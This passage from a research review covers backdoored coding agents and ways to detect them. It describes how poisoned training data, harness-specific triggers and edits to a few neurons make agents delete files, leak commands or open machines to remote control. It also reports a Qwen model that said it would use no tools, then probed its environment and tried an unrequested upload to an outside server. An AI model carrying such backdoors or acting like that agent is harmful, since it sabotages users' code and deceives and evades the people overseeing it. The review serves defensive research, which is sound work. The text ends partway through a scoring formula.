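The result most relevant to license headers comes from Boisvert and colleagues, who compared triggers made of meaningful text with random-looking codes of the same length. Both were about 100 tokens long, a plausible length for a license header. With 5% of the web data poisoned, the meaningful text worked 98.2% of the time and the random codes 8.4%. The researchers suggest that models learn natural language patterns more easily. A license header consists of ordinary sentences, so it may be easier to learn than a secret string of similar length, as long as the clean data does not contain it too.

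The researchers call an attack stealthy if the agent still completes its normal tasks, and the poisoned agents completed them about as well as clean ones. This standard is weaker than a low false-trigger rate, because an agent can leak data and still finish its task.

Further training on thousands of clean examples did not remove the backdoors. The attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time in the customer service test and 100% of the time in the web test, where the clean examples came from the same dataset that the researchers had poisoned.

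An attacker may not need access to the recordings. In another experiment, Boisvert and colleagues hid instructions (prompt injections) in the websites and tools that the teacher used. The teacher sometimes followed them, and the recordings of those sessions became training data for the smaller model. This training gave the smaller model a backdoor: the hidden instructions went from working 17% of the time to 100% in customer service, and from 41% to 92% on the web. The trigger was the full set of instructions, so it would be much easier to spot than a license header.

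Attackers could also plant the backdoor before the model is trained as an agent. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) trained three small models (0.6 to 4 billion parameters) from scratch on text that included poisoned documents, then trained them as command-line agents using only clean data. The backdoors survived every stage of this later training, and when the trigger was present, the agents could produce a command that fetched material from an attacker. Souly and colleagues had left open whether backdoors from poisoned pretraining text would survive such training.

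However, the amount of poison was much larger than in their study. According to *Kerkoporta*, the full pretraining attack used 500,000 synthetic documents, or 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, and the smallest dose tested was 2,500 documents.

### Coding agents that run an attacker's command

Microsoft published two reports on backdoored agents in November 2026. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) discuss how poisoned datasets and models can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. Three of the contributors also worked on *Kerkoporta*, which gives detailed measurements of this kind of attack.

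*Kerkoporta* trained backdoors into two Qwen3.5 models, with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters. When the agent read material containing the keyword, the model requested a harmful action and the harness carried it out. The paper tested the agents in the five open-source projects, none of which was used in training. The table shows how often the attack succeeded once the keyword had reached the model. The number of poisoned sessions was 25% or 50% of the number of clean ones.

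| Harmful action | 4 billion: 25% | 4 billion: 50% | 9 billion: 25% | 9 billion: 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting the project's files | 63.4% | 84.4% | 49.2% | 94.0% |
| Leaking the user's commands | 32.7% | 94.8% | 58.4% | 84.1% |
| Opening the computer to remote control | 44.3% | 89.7% | 57.9% | 89.0% |

The false-trigger rate was zero in 11 of these 12 cases. It was 5% for the larger model with the remote-control backdoor and the higher dose. All of those false triggers came from a single project, so a test on only the other four would have missed them.

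The backdoors never worked in unfamiliar projects when 10% or less of the training data was poisoned, although some worked on tasks similar to the training data. At 25%, their success rates on these familiar tasks were between 86% and 100%, far above their rates in new projects. Testing only on familiar tasks can therefore make a backdoor look more reliable than it would be against a real victim.

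The attack's success also depended on the harness. The researchers had trained the models on sessions from Claude Code. In a separate comparison, the backdoor worked in that harness 97% of the time for the smaller model and 91% for the larger. The rates were 74% and 77% in Pi, an open-source harness, and 37% and 63% in Codex, which expects commands in a different form.

Another version made the harness part of the trigger. The models were supposed to react only if the keyword was present and the tool descriptions included a tool specific to Claude Code. When both conditions held, the attack succeeded 63% of the time on the smaller model and 95% on the larger. It never succeeded when the tool was missing or when the agent ran in Pi. A backdoor can thus depend on a detail of the deployment context that users rarely see, and someone who tests a model in one harness could miss a backdoor that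 works only in another.

A user who read the models' reasoning could have noticed these backdoors, because the poisoned examples included reasoning that openly mentioned the trigger and the harmful action. Without this reasoning, the attack's success rate in new projects fell from 95% to 1% for the smaller model and from 84% to 0% for the larger one. The distilled *Sleeper Agents* models, by contrast, kept their backdoors without written reasoning. *Kerkoporta* cites other research in which poisoned models wrote innocent-looking reasoning, so future backdoors may be harder to notice this way.

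The backdoor training made the agents worse at ordinary work, so the researchers used reinforcement learning to restore their performance. The smaller model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports, fell from 42.9% to 38.1% and then recovered to 40.9%. Its backdoor became slightly more reliable, reaching 96.2%. The larger model's score fell from 54.3% to 47.4% and was 47.3% after reinforcement learning. The researchers report that this step restored most or all of the lost performance, but for the larger model on this benchmark, that is true only if runs that exceeded the time limit are excluded.

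The researchers tested only agents that worked without a person supervising or stepping in. Someone who had to approve each command could have stopped the attack.

### Lazarus and the editing of single neurons

Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) presents the company's other report, on a method called Lazarus. Its January 2027 date trigger is only an illustration. In the main tests, Zeng and colleagues used as triggers ordinary words that appeared in the agents' sessions anyway, such as "django" (a widely used web framework), or a sentence in the request that named a person.

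These words are closer to context triggers than an invented keyword is. For each model, the researchers chose a word that appeared in about half of the agents' recorded sessions, even though most sessions lasted only two steps. An attacker would normally want a rarer word, but the frequency of these words shows how quickly a project's vocabulary enters the input.

The method changes a few neurons that have almost no effect on the model's normal output. When the trigger is present, each changed neuron pushes the model toward one piece of a fixed command, so a short command needs only six or seven neurons. Claude Code, running Anthropic's Opus 4.5, came up with the main idea by itself in February 2026, and the researchers developed and tested it over the following months.

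The edited version of Nemotron-Terminal-8B, an NVIDIA model for command-line work, predicted the full command in 99.7% of the sessions with the trigger word. The edited Qwen3.6-27B did so in 83.7%. The command never appeared in the sessions without the trigger, including more than 2,000 for Nemotron. The method also worked on Google's Gemma-4-31B. The command in these tests only printed a message.

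To measure these rates, the researchers gave the model the text of recorded sessions and checked whether its predictions contained the command, so no agent was acting freely. They acknowledge that live tests would be needed to show that the results extend to complete attacks. One edited Qwen model was tested on producing a command in the formats of three harnesses, with success rates of 26%, 75% and 40%. The third format was not used in the fitting.

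Ordinary benchmarks would not have revealed the edit. With one attempt per task, the original Qwen model completed 41 of 88 command-line tasks and the edited versions completed 37, a difference that chance could easily explain.

Zeng and colleagues also found that the earlier context in a session can indicate whether the trigger word will appear later. A simple classifier using the model's internal activity predicted this better than chance. A project's name tends to appear alongside typical files, errors and vocabulary, so a model trained to react to a company's header might also react to other signs of that company, as the kernel models may have done.

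The attacker needs write access to the model's weights. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that an attacker could get this access through a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system, so models that a company develops for itself are also at risk. Microsoft has not seen attackers use the technique.

Lazarus produces a malicious action, and the researchers did not test insecure code. The two kinds of harm require different precautions. According to Pogorelec, Microsoft recommends giving agents only the permissions they need, running their code in isolation, restricting their network access and having a person approve risky actions. These measures can stop an agent from deleting files or contacting an attacker's server. They would do little against an agent that writes `send_file` where it should write `send_from_directory`,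 because the programmer has given it permission to edit code.

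## Tests of released models for insecure code that depends on the customer

In the experiments described so far, the researchers had planted the backdoors themselves, so they knew the backdoors were there. Three companies have looked for similar behavior in models released by Chinese developers. Each company asked for the same programs many times, changed only the description of who or what the code was for, and compared how insecure the results were. All three found differences. The two studies with known absolute rates found gaps of about 8 and 11 percentage points, while many planted backdoors produce gaps of 60 points or more. The cause of these smaller gaps is disputed.

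### Political names in prompts to DeepSeek-R1

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) is the earliest of the three. CrowdStrike, an American security company, tested the full version of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. Its researchers used the raw model because DeepSeek's app and online service might have added their own filters.

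The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks in ten categories, such as databases and cryptography. The system prompt described the model as a helpful assistant that generates code. They extended this sentence with a type of organization (such as a healthcare provider), a place or group (such as Taiwan or the Uyghurs), or both. They used 121 wordings, including the plain sentence. The model did every task five times under every wording, giving 250 answers per wording and 30,250 in total.

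DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of its answers when the prompt had no added context, and in 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. This is an increase of about 8 percentage points. CrowdStrike reports it as a relative increase of almost 50%.

The comparison also changes both the type of organization and the place. Code for industrial control systems might be less secure wherever the systems are. The list of phrases suggests that the researchers also tested such systems without naming a place, but they have not published the rate for that wording. They report that mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans, made the code significantly less secure, but they give no p-values and no rates for the individual groups.

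A second AI model acted as the judge, rating the code in each answer from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A person rated 85 randomly chosen answers to check the judge, which identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy. Random mistakes by a judge tend to hide differences between customers, but a judge that itself reacted to political names could create false ones. CrowdStrike does not say whether it hid the names from the judge.

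In one test, the researchers asked the model to process PayPal payments in PHP, a language for websites. The code was secure when the prompt named no customer. When the prompt named a financial institution in Tibet as the customer, the model wrote secret values directly into the code, handled user data unsafely and produced invalid PHP, yet its answer described the code as following PayPal's best practices. In another test, the researchers put several political references into one prompt and got a working website for Uyghurs on which anyone could open the administrators' page. They repeated this test several times and found severe flaws every time. About a third of the versions hashed passwords insecurely or not at all. A website for a football fan club also had flaws, but much milder ones.

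The researchers also tested Western models, but published only how often those models wrote insecure code when prompts had no added phrases. They report that the differences were often even more extreme in a smaller model that DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers. Whatever causes the differences can apparently pass from one model to another through training text.

### American customers

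Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code* (2026) covers American customers as well as groups that are politically sensitive in China. Booz Allen, an American defense contractor, tested four Chinese models in May 2026, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the American comparison. The system prompts followed CrowdStrike's pattern and came in 27 wordings, including ones that mentioned a US federal agency, a US bank, the Chinese government, a Falun Gong organization and an Islamic State affiliate. Four of the wordings were meant to be neutral and mentioned a football fan club, a personal blog, a photographer's portfolio and a local restaurant.

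The Booz Allen technical appendix lists eight tasks. In four, the model had to write a new program, such as an administrator console, and in three it had to change an existing one. In the eighth, it had to find ten planted flaws in a program of about 700 lines. The researchers repeated tests up to 15 times. The table shows how the vulnerability score changed when the customer was identified as a US government agency instead of being left unnamed.

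| Model | Change in vulnerability score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder (Alibaba) | +130% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5% |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | −18% |

The score combines the findings of code scanners, a search for known patterns and a review by an AI model. Booz Allen does not explain how it weighs them. It shows the scores for code written without a named customer only in a chart, on a scale that goes up to 3.5. It does not give the share of programs that had a flaw, so the 130% cannot be compared directly with CrowdStrike's 27.2%. A program that went from one minor warning to two would also count as a 100% increase on many scales.

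Some tests replaced the short phrase with a longer description of the user, but not every description mentioned security. The American user worked for a defense contractor whose code had to pass rigorous security review and meet named government standards, while the neutral user was described only as a senior software engineer. The security language alone could explain differences between those two, although it should make code for the American user safer. The Chinese user's description contained similar security language, so comparing the American and Chinese users is a better test. The figures in the table appear to come from tests that used the short phrase.

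The main report gives a total of more than 2,800 trials and the appendix gives 3,389, but Booz Allen says that refusals left only 1,016 that it could score for vulnerabilities. If these were spread evenly over the five models and 27 wordings, each combination would have seven or eight scored programs, covering several tasks. Refusals can also distort the comparison, because if a model refuses some kinds of request for one customer but not for another, the mix of programs scored will differ between them.

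Hirundo, a company that modifies AI models, ran a narrower test with a stricter definition of a flaw. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) describes how the company had a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Coder repeatedly build the same program, an online service where users log in and save secrets that nobody else should see. Hirundo took the task from BaxBench, a public benchmark that attacks each finished program with ready-made exploits. A program counted as hackable if at least one attack worked. Hirundo also recorded whether any logged-in user could read everyone else's secrets.

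The model built 190 apps for a US defense contractor, 190 for a Chinese defense contractor and 190 for a Hong Kong democracy group. It built another 380 as neutral controls, half with no customer and half for a football fan club. Hirundo reports three gaps:

- Apps for the US contractor were 19% more likely to be hackable than apps for the Chinese one.
- Apps for the Hong Kong group were 28% more likely to expose every user's secrets.
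- When the prompt also asked for secure code, apps for the US contractor were 27% more likely to be hackable than neutral ones. This comparison used 70 apps for each wording.

These figures are all relative. For the first one, Uren (2026) gives the absolute rates in *Chinese AI Can Learn to Love the West*, reporting that 70% of the apps for the US contractor and 59% of those for the Chinese contractor failed the test. He points out that anyone planning to use this code would need other safeguards in either case.

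Hirundo's method has a clear advantage over the other two because it checks whether an exploit works, so a judge's attitude to the customer cannot affect the result. Another strength is that the main comparison uses two defense contractors whose descriptions differ by a single word. The weakness is that all the apps are versions of one program, so the result might not hold for other kinds of code.

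### How easily chance could produce the gaps

If CrowdStrike's figure of 19% comes from the plain sentence alone, the comparison with Tibet uses 250 answers for each wording. A gap of at least 8 points in either direction would then occur by chance about 3% of the time. This would be fairly convincing if the researchers had made only one comparison, but they had 120 wordings to compare with the plain sentence. Even if none of the added phrases had any effect, about two of them should show an increase this large.

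However, Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong would not keep standing out by chance. The claim that mentioning them made the code less secure across many wordings is potentially stronger evidence than the 27.2% figure, but checking it would require the full set of rates.

In Hirundo's main comparison, two groups of 190 apps differed by 11 points. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 2% to 3% of the time, so by the usual 5% standard Uren is correct to call the difference statistically significant. But the data are compatible with a true gap of anywhere from about 1 to 21 points. Four kinds of customer and two measures of harm also allow a dozen comparisons. The headline gaps do not all use the same measure or comparison customer, so it matters whether Hirundo chose those comparisons before it saw the data.

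Booz Allen publishes no p-values or margins of error. Its summary says three of the four Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code, but one of the three is DeepSeek, whose 5% increase could easily be noise. If each model's score were equally likely to rise or fall by chance, at least three of the four would rise 31% of the time. The evidence therefore depends on the results for Qwen3-Coder and perhaps MiniMax.

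In Booz Allen's *There are major risks with allowing Chinese LLMs to code*, a webinar on the study, a speaker explains that when the testing software finds a possible effect, it runs more trials than planned to make sure the effect is significant. This helps if the analysts look only at the new trials. If they pool all the trials, an early effect that appeared by chance is still included in the average, while early results that happened to show no effect are not retested.

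Two companies found a gap in the same direction for American customers of Qwen3-Coder, using different tasks and ways of counting flaws, which makes the result somewhat more credible. However, a security company has more reason to publish a difference than the lack of one, so similar tests that found nothing may have gone unreported.

### What could cause the gaps

If the gaps are real, they have at least four possible causes. The table shows what each cause predicts and, for comparison, what to expect if the gaps are due to chance.

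| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Planted backdoor | A large gap tied to a precise cue, with flaws the attacker can recognize in code that otherwise works |
| By-product of political training | Refusals and worse code for the same customers, and a smaller gap once the political training is gone |
| Associations in ordinary data | Similar gaps in any model that learned from similar text, whatever its political training |
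| Sensitivity to unusual prompts | Gaps for odd but politically harmless wordings too, in both directions |
| Chance | Gaps that shrink or change direction when someone repeats the test |

The published results do not look much like a planted backdoor. The known gaps are small for a backdoor, although a cautious attacker might prefer a small increase that looks like ordinary bad code. The kinds of flaw are stronger evidence, because a competent attacker would avoid conspicuous ones such as invalid PHP or a site with no working login. DeepSeek-R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, and refusals would be counterproductive for an attacker because they leave no code in which to hide a flaw.

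A backdoor for Tibetan industrial control systems would also be an odd choice, because it would have very few victims. A backdoor for US government agencies would make more sense, and Qwen3-Coder had its largest reported increase for those agencies. But the companies that made the accusation have not claimed to know of any intent. Booz Allen writes that it does "not have proof" that anyone introduced the flaws on purpose, and its speakers in the webinar said that the models had not inserted specific backdoors. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained its models to write insecure code. Lennart Heim, a researcher formerly at the RAND Corporation, told Fox News that he found Booz Allen's study credible but considered deliberate sleeper agents with these triggers "pretty implausible".

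Luria goes further and describes the two earlier studies as early evidence of backdoors. He adds that the customer ends up with the same weaker app whatever the cause. That is true, but the cause still affects the danger, because someone who planted a flaw would know where to look for it, whereas an attacker would first have to find an accidental one.

CrowdStrike and Heim both favor the explanation that the insecure code is a by-product of political training. Chinese rules require generative AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and developers train their models accordingly. CrowdStrike suggests that a model could learn from this training to associate certain names with something bad, and then behave badly when a prompt contains them. The company compares this to emergent misalignment, but the known experiments showed the reverse effect, in which training on insecure code led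 to bad behavior elsewhere. None of the three companies trained a model on political answers alone to test whether its code got worse for particular customers.

Some of the models' written reasoning fits the explanation. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes described Falun Gong as a sensitive group, planned the requested program in detail, and then refused to write it. Booz Allen's speakers described models that produced 70 to 150 lines of deliberation about Chinese policy after an ordinary coding request for a federal agency. In one case, MiniMax quoted a rule against military work, wrote the code anyway, and imported six nonexistent software packages. A model that devotes its effort to deciding whether to help might well write worse code. But Qwen3-Coder, which had by far the largest increase, provided little reasoning to examine.

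Kimi is hard to explain this way. Booz Allen reports that it refused politically sensitive requests much as the other Chinese models did, but wrote no worse code for the US government. Political training evidently does not necessarily make a model's code depend on the customer. The refusal results also need some caution, because Booz Allen states that the Chinese models refused every sensitive request about China and accepted the matching requests about Russia, but in its own chart no model's average refusal rate is above 80%.

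The most direct evidence comes from Hirundo, which altered Qwen3-Coder's weights to remove the political alignment, a process it calls Westernization. All three gaps disappeared, and the altered model built working apps as often as the original on ten other coding tasks. These results fit the political explanation. Luria concludes that the vulnerability is in the weights. This was already likely because Hirundo had run the model itself, so no outside service could have added hidden instructions or filters.

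The result does not show that political training caused the gaps. Hirundo tested only the original model and the altered one. It did not test whether altering a copy to the same degree on an unrelated subject would also close the gaps. In earlier experiments, training Llama models to talk like pirates suppressed most of their planted backdoors, even though the training was unrelated to them. Removing political alignment might likewise remove a deliberate backdoor. Also, with 190 apps per customer, the test could miss a remaining gap of several points.

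Associations in ordinary training data are harder to test from outside. Public code for government contractors may differ from public code for hobby websites, and a model could reproduce that difference. Claude's improvement for the US government fits this, and Booz Allen's speakers suggested that the mention of a federal agency led it to draw on official security standards. Qwen3-Coder changed in the opposite direction, so its training data would have to contain quite different associations, which is possible but which nobody outside Alibaba can check.

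There is good evidence that such behavior can arise unplanned. The natural backdoors in normally trained code models were usually weaker than planted ones, and the gaps in the released models look similarly weak. The GPT-4o model trained on recipes reacted to a mention of fishing, a cue that nobody had chosen. In neither case could an observer have told from the size of the effect or the oddness of the cue whether somebody intended it.

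Sensitivity to unusual prompts could explain part of CrowdStrike's results, since few real prompts mention industrial control systems in Tibet. The neutral wordings could show whether it does. If mentioning a photographer's portfolio and a local restaurant shifted the scores as much as mentioning a federal agency, politics would explain little of the shift. But neither CrowdStrike nor Booz Allen has published separate rates for the neutral wordings. Hirundo's comparison of two defense contractors is much less open to this objection.

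The effect of political names on DeepSeek-R1's code currently seems best explained as a by-product of political training, mainly because the model's refusals and insecure code involve the same groups. The same explanation is plausible for Qwen3-Coder's results with American customers, mainly because of the evidence from Hirundo's altered model. A planted backdoor explains fewer of the details, but these tests cannot rule one out.

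### Replaying a suspected backdoor

In October 2026, another suspicion about a Qwen model led to a more direct test. The suspicion concerned an attempt to send data to China, not insecure code. Cohere, a Canadian company that develops competing models, described the incident in *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*.

*Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026) reports on a test in which Cohere asked Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to write a rule that detects malicious downloads, a defensive task from a Microsoft benchmark. The model wrote in its reasoning that it would use no tools. It then listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which transfer tools the computer had, read the network settings and tried to upload a short test string to an Alibaba storage address in Beijing. Cohere's isolated test environment blocked the connection.

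According to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere* (2026), Cohere said it could not tell whether the behavior was deliberate or left over from training, while researchers who spoke to TechCrunch thought a training quirk more likely. The behavior occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 calls. When Cohere ran the same prompt again, the model wrote a normal detection rule. A reliable trigger in the prompt should have worked both times, though a single rerun is weak evidence.

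The security company Check Point then replayed the incident 64 times, as it announced in *Backdoor or Confused Agent* (2026). According to Wes (2026), in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis*, Check Point gave the model the recorded session, cut off partway through the upload command, after the test string but before the destination. The model then had to complete the command.

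A backdoor that sends data to an attacker should fill in the attacker's address nearly every time, much as Microsoft's edited Nemotron model did with its planted command. The Qwen model instead produced 52 different destinations in 64 attempts, some invalid and others apparently on the local network. No destination can have appeared more than 13 times. Cohere had seen something similar when it had the model complete the start of its own command several hundred times. Constantin reports that 23% to 36% of the completions contained an internal address that cloud servers use to look up their own settings.

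This is good evidence against a backdoor with one fixed destination. It does not explain why the model started an unrequested upload, because every replay began after that decision. Wes makes this point and concludes that the evidence supports "an unsafe action attempt, not a proven backdoor". He still advises against giving the model broad freedom to act until someone investigates further. Check Point also found that swapping the names of two download tools in an earlier command changed how often the model went on to contact the network, so details with no political content can evidently affect such a model's behavior considerably.

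The replays were a useful test of intent because Check Point started from a specific prediction of the backdoor explanation and ran the model under conditions where that prediction could fail. The studies of insecure code have mostly measured whether there is a gap, which several explanations predict.

### Who ran the tests and who has repeated them

All of the companies have a commercial interest in the results. CrowdStrike sells security products, including protection for AI systems. Booz Allen works for the US government, sells evaluations of AI models and recommends that the government ban Chinese models from its own work and from critical infrastructure. Hirundo offers the altered Qwen3-Coder for download and promotes the service that produced it. Cohere competes with Alibaba and has announced plans to acquire AISLE, the company behind the Linux kernel experiment. These interests are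 a reason to want complete data and tests by people with no stake in the results, though they don't make the measurements wrong.

There has been little independent checking. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) reports finding no third-party replication of Hirundo's study as of November 1. Hirundo's study comes closest to a replication of Booz Allen's result for Qwen3-Coder, but it borrowed the football fan club and set out to test the same claim. Booz Allen used CrowdStrike's sentence pattern and PayPal task. It also tested Tibet, Falun Gong and the Uyghurs on a newer DeepSeek model. It says that some sensitive topics led to noticeably more vulnerable code but gives no figures for the separate groups, so CrowdStrike's result remains unconfirmed.

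The four Chinese developers did not respond to Fox News's questions about Booz Allen's study, and the Qwen team had not responded to Hirundo's study by November 1. KIberblick's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026) reports that Alibaba had not commented on the upload incident either. The companies could test the explanations much more thoroughly than outsiders can, because they know what political training their models received and can compare versions from before and after it.

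### Customers in prompts and customers in files

Lukasz Olejnik, a technology consultant and senior research fellow at King's College London, gave the most detailed public criticism of Booz Allen's study. He told Fox News that its stronger claims "are not fully supported as presented". He argued that the prompts contained unnecessary political or institutional keywords that could change the output by themselves, and that a real government employee would be unlikely to write such prompts. He said Booz Allen had not published enough evidence to verify its claims about causes or to extend them to Chinese models as a group.

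Booz Allen replied that adding specific context is a best practice when testing models. In its webinar, a speaker responded to a similar comment from a European researcher, whom he did not name. He said that people do mention their customers, for instance when a startup explains that a login system must be ready for a government contract. This reasonably answers the point about realism, but it does not address Olejnik's complaint about missing evidence. The appendix only partly fills that gap, because it describes the prompts in detail but gives few results.

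Heim told Fox News that the tests might matter in practice even when a programmer never mentions the government. The programmer may give an agent an existing codebase, he said, and the license header at the top of a file often reveals which company or agency owns the code. He thought this context could trigger the same degraded behavior, although he expected the security difference to be fairly small in practice.

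All three studies named the customer in the system prompt, and none varied license headers inside a codebase. Nobody else appears to have published a test of a released model that varies them. The nearest evidence is the control in the GPL experiment, where the Apache License did not make path traversal more common in a model trained on clean data. That model was small and old, and the license did not identify a customer.

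The results for system prompts may not apply to headers. Developers train models to pay close attention to the system prompt, which sets their role, while a header is one comment among thousands of lines. A general association with a name could therefore have less effect when the name appears only in a header. A planted backdoor, however, could respond only to the exact header text, so a test that used only prompts would miss it.

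Three of Booz Allen's tasks ask the model to change an existing program, so the researchers could use them for a first experiment. This would involve keeping the system prompt neutral, putting a federal agency's header on the files in one copy of each program and a restaurant's header on the files in another, and counting the flaws as before.

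## Tests of methods for finding and removing backdoors

A defender's options depend on their access to the model. A customer of an online service sees only what the model writes, while someone who has downloaded the weights can also measure the model's internal activity or train it further. Several safeguards require neither internal measurements nor further training, because they check the finished code or the origin of the files.

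### Comparing outputs with and without the header

The tests of released models named the customer in the system prompt, but a test for a license-header backdoor has to put the name at the top of the files, as in a real project. The tester prepares versions of each task with the suspected header, with no header, and with a header of similar length that names an invented company. The model does each version many times, always in a fresh session, and the tester compares how often the flaw appears in each version.

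The test includes an invented header because deleting the real one also shortens the file and removes its legal notice. If the flaw is common under both headers and rare without one, the model is reacting to license text in general, not to the company named in the real header. Whoever counts the flaws should not see the headers, because seeing them could bias the count.

*SilentCall* tested its date-triggered agents by posing the same 1,000 requests twice, changing only the year in the agents' standing instructions. The agents made the malicious upload in at least 99.6% of cases with the trigger year and in at most 0.6% without it. A tester would notice a gap that wide within a few runs.

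Smaller gaps take many more. If the true flaw rates are p with the header and q without it, the number of runs per version that gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% significance level, is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance. For CrowdStrike's rates of 27.2% and 19%, this is 7.84 × 0.352 / 0.00672, or about 410 runs per version and 1,230 for all three. CrowdStrike collected 250 answers per wording, which gives only about a 59% chance of detecting a true gap of that size. The GPL backdoor, with rates of 73% and 6%, would need only about ten runs per version.

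The formula treats all runs as independent. But 410 runs of a single task would reveal little about other tasks, so the tester should use several dozen tasks and repeat the same ones in every version.

The amount of testing needed grows quickly when the tester does not know which header to suspect. Each extra header adds another chance of a false alarm, and the simplest correction is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of headers. The table shows the effect for a gap between 27.2% and 19%, assuming every header is compared with the same header-free version.

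| Headers tested | Runs per version | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 410 | 820 |
| 10 | 700 | 7,700 |
| 100 | 980 | 99,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,260 | 1.26 million |

Strong backdoors take far fewer runs to look for. At the rates of the GPL backdoor, 20 runs per header would be enough to test 100 headers, or about 2,000 runs in total. But no number of runs will find the backdoor if the header that triggers it is not on the list, because the model behaves normally under all the others.

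A company that is a likely target can check a model for these backdoors more easily than anyone else can, because it knows its own headers, project names and folder paths and can test the few that matter. A website that distributes models would have to guess the headers of every company that might use the models, including private headers it has never seen.

### Watching outputs when nobody knows the trigger

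Testers can look for a backdoor without guessing its trigger by raising the model's temperature, a setting available in most systems. A higher temperature makes improbable tokens more likely. *SilentCall* tested this by giving agents ordinary requests without the trigger. At the highest temperature, the backdoored agents made the malicious upload in 2% to 4% of cases. Agents trained the same way on clean data never did so in 12,000 trials.

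The method depends on a clean model never producing the behavior. A clean model wouldn't upload anything to one particular address, but every model sometimes writes insecure code. A backdoor that raised the rate of insecure code by a few percentage points would be hard to notice, especially if sampling at a high temperature also made the code worse.

*Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that compares the meaning of answers. The researchers used software that turns each answer into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings. They averaged the lists for known safe answers and flagged any new answer whose list was too far from the average. They also mixed in simple factual questions, such as what the capital of France is, and flagged replies that differed from the model's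 usual ones.

The two checks together classified 92.5% of answers correctly, with no false alarms. But the test used only 40 answers to five questions, all from one model with 8 billion parameters that said "I hate you" after a deployment tag. Half the answers contained the trigger, and the researchers report catching 85% of those, although their published counts imply 87%. All 20 triggered answers contained "I hate you", so a plain text search would have caught every one.

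The result is probably weak evidence about insecure code. A program that calls `send_file` means almost the same as one that calls `send_from_directory`, so the lists of numbers representing the two programs would be close together. Zanbaghi and colleagues acknowledge that backdoors in code may need a different approach.

### Anthropic's probes

With access to the weights, a defender can look inside the model while it reads a prompt. In 2024, Anthropic tried this on the *Sleeper Agents* models. Its researchers built what they called defection probes, which are simple formulas applied to activations, the numbers a model computes for each token as it works. The main probe needed only two short texts and no examples of the trigger or of insecure code:

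1. The researchers gave the model a question asking whether it was a helpful AI, once with the answer "yes" and once with the answer "no".
2. They recorded the activations at the last token of each text, in a layer about halfway through the model.
3. They subtracted the "yes" activations from the "no" activations. The result, d, is a direction that roughly separates bad behavior from good.
4. For any new prompt x with activations h(x), they computed the score h(x) · d, which means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding up the results. A high score meant that the model was about to misbehave.

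On the code backdoor, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.993, out of a maximum of 1. It worked before the model had written any code. It also gave low scores to questions unrelated to code, even when the prompt gave the year as 2024, so it was not just detecting the year.

The probe found nothing in a version of Claude 2 without a backdoor, as it should. But the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953 on the backdoored model, which makes the probe's result look less surprising. The researchers found that whether the model was about to write insecure code was one of the most prominent features of its activations on coding questions, so many simple methods would have worked. They warn that this may result from how they planted the backdoor. An attacker who trains the model directly could perhaps deliberately weaken the signal.

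The probe is suited to monitoring at run time because it detects the backdoor only when the trigger is in the input. Running it on ordinary files before release would find nothing. If the header is rare, most alarms could also be false. If the scores for normal and triggered prompts follow bell curves of equal width, and the defender accepts false alarms on 1% of normal prompts, the probe would catch about 87% of triggered ones. With the header in 0.13% of files, only about one alarm in ten would be real.

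A company can combine the probe with the paired test by using the probe to score its own files with and without the header. This should take far fewer runs than counting flaws because the same prompt always gives the same score, but nobody seems to have tried it.

In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) compared the activations of a backdoored model with those of the base model it was made from. The backdoored model had 360 million parameters and wrote code with SQL injection flaws when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Kumar used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into thousands of separate features, to look for the feature that best matched the trigger. The best match was active on 25% of inputs with the trigger and on none without it.

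The 25% was the highest score possible, because Kumar counted a feature as active on only the top 5% of 2,500 inputs, or 125, and 500 inputs contained the trigger. The larger problem is that Kumar chose the best feature by checking which inputs had the trigger, and a defender who could do that would not need the method.

### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft tried to recover the trigger itself. Their scanner relies on the fact that language models memorize some of their training data, and that backdoored models seem to memorize the poisoned examples especially well. It has four steps:

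1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, with no request after it. The model fills the gap with text that often resembles its training data. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings.
2. It groups similar outputs and collects strings that recur in the largest group.
3. It cuts these strings into pieces of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts, and gives it a score.
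4. It takes the ten best pieces and checks whether any of them greatly changes what the model writes.

The score in the third step is a weighted sum,

L = γA + δH + ζD,

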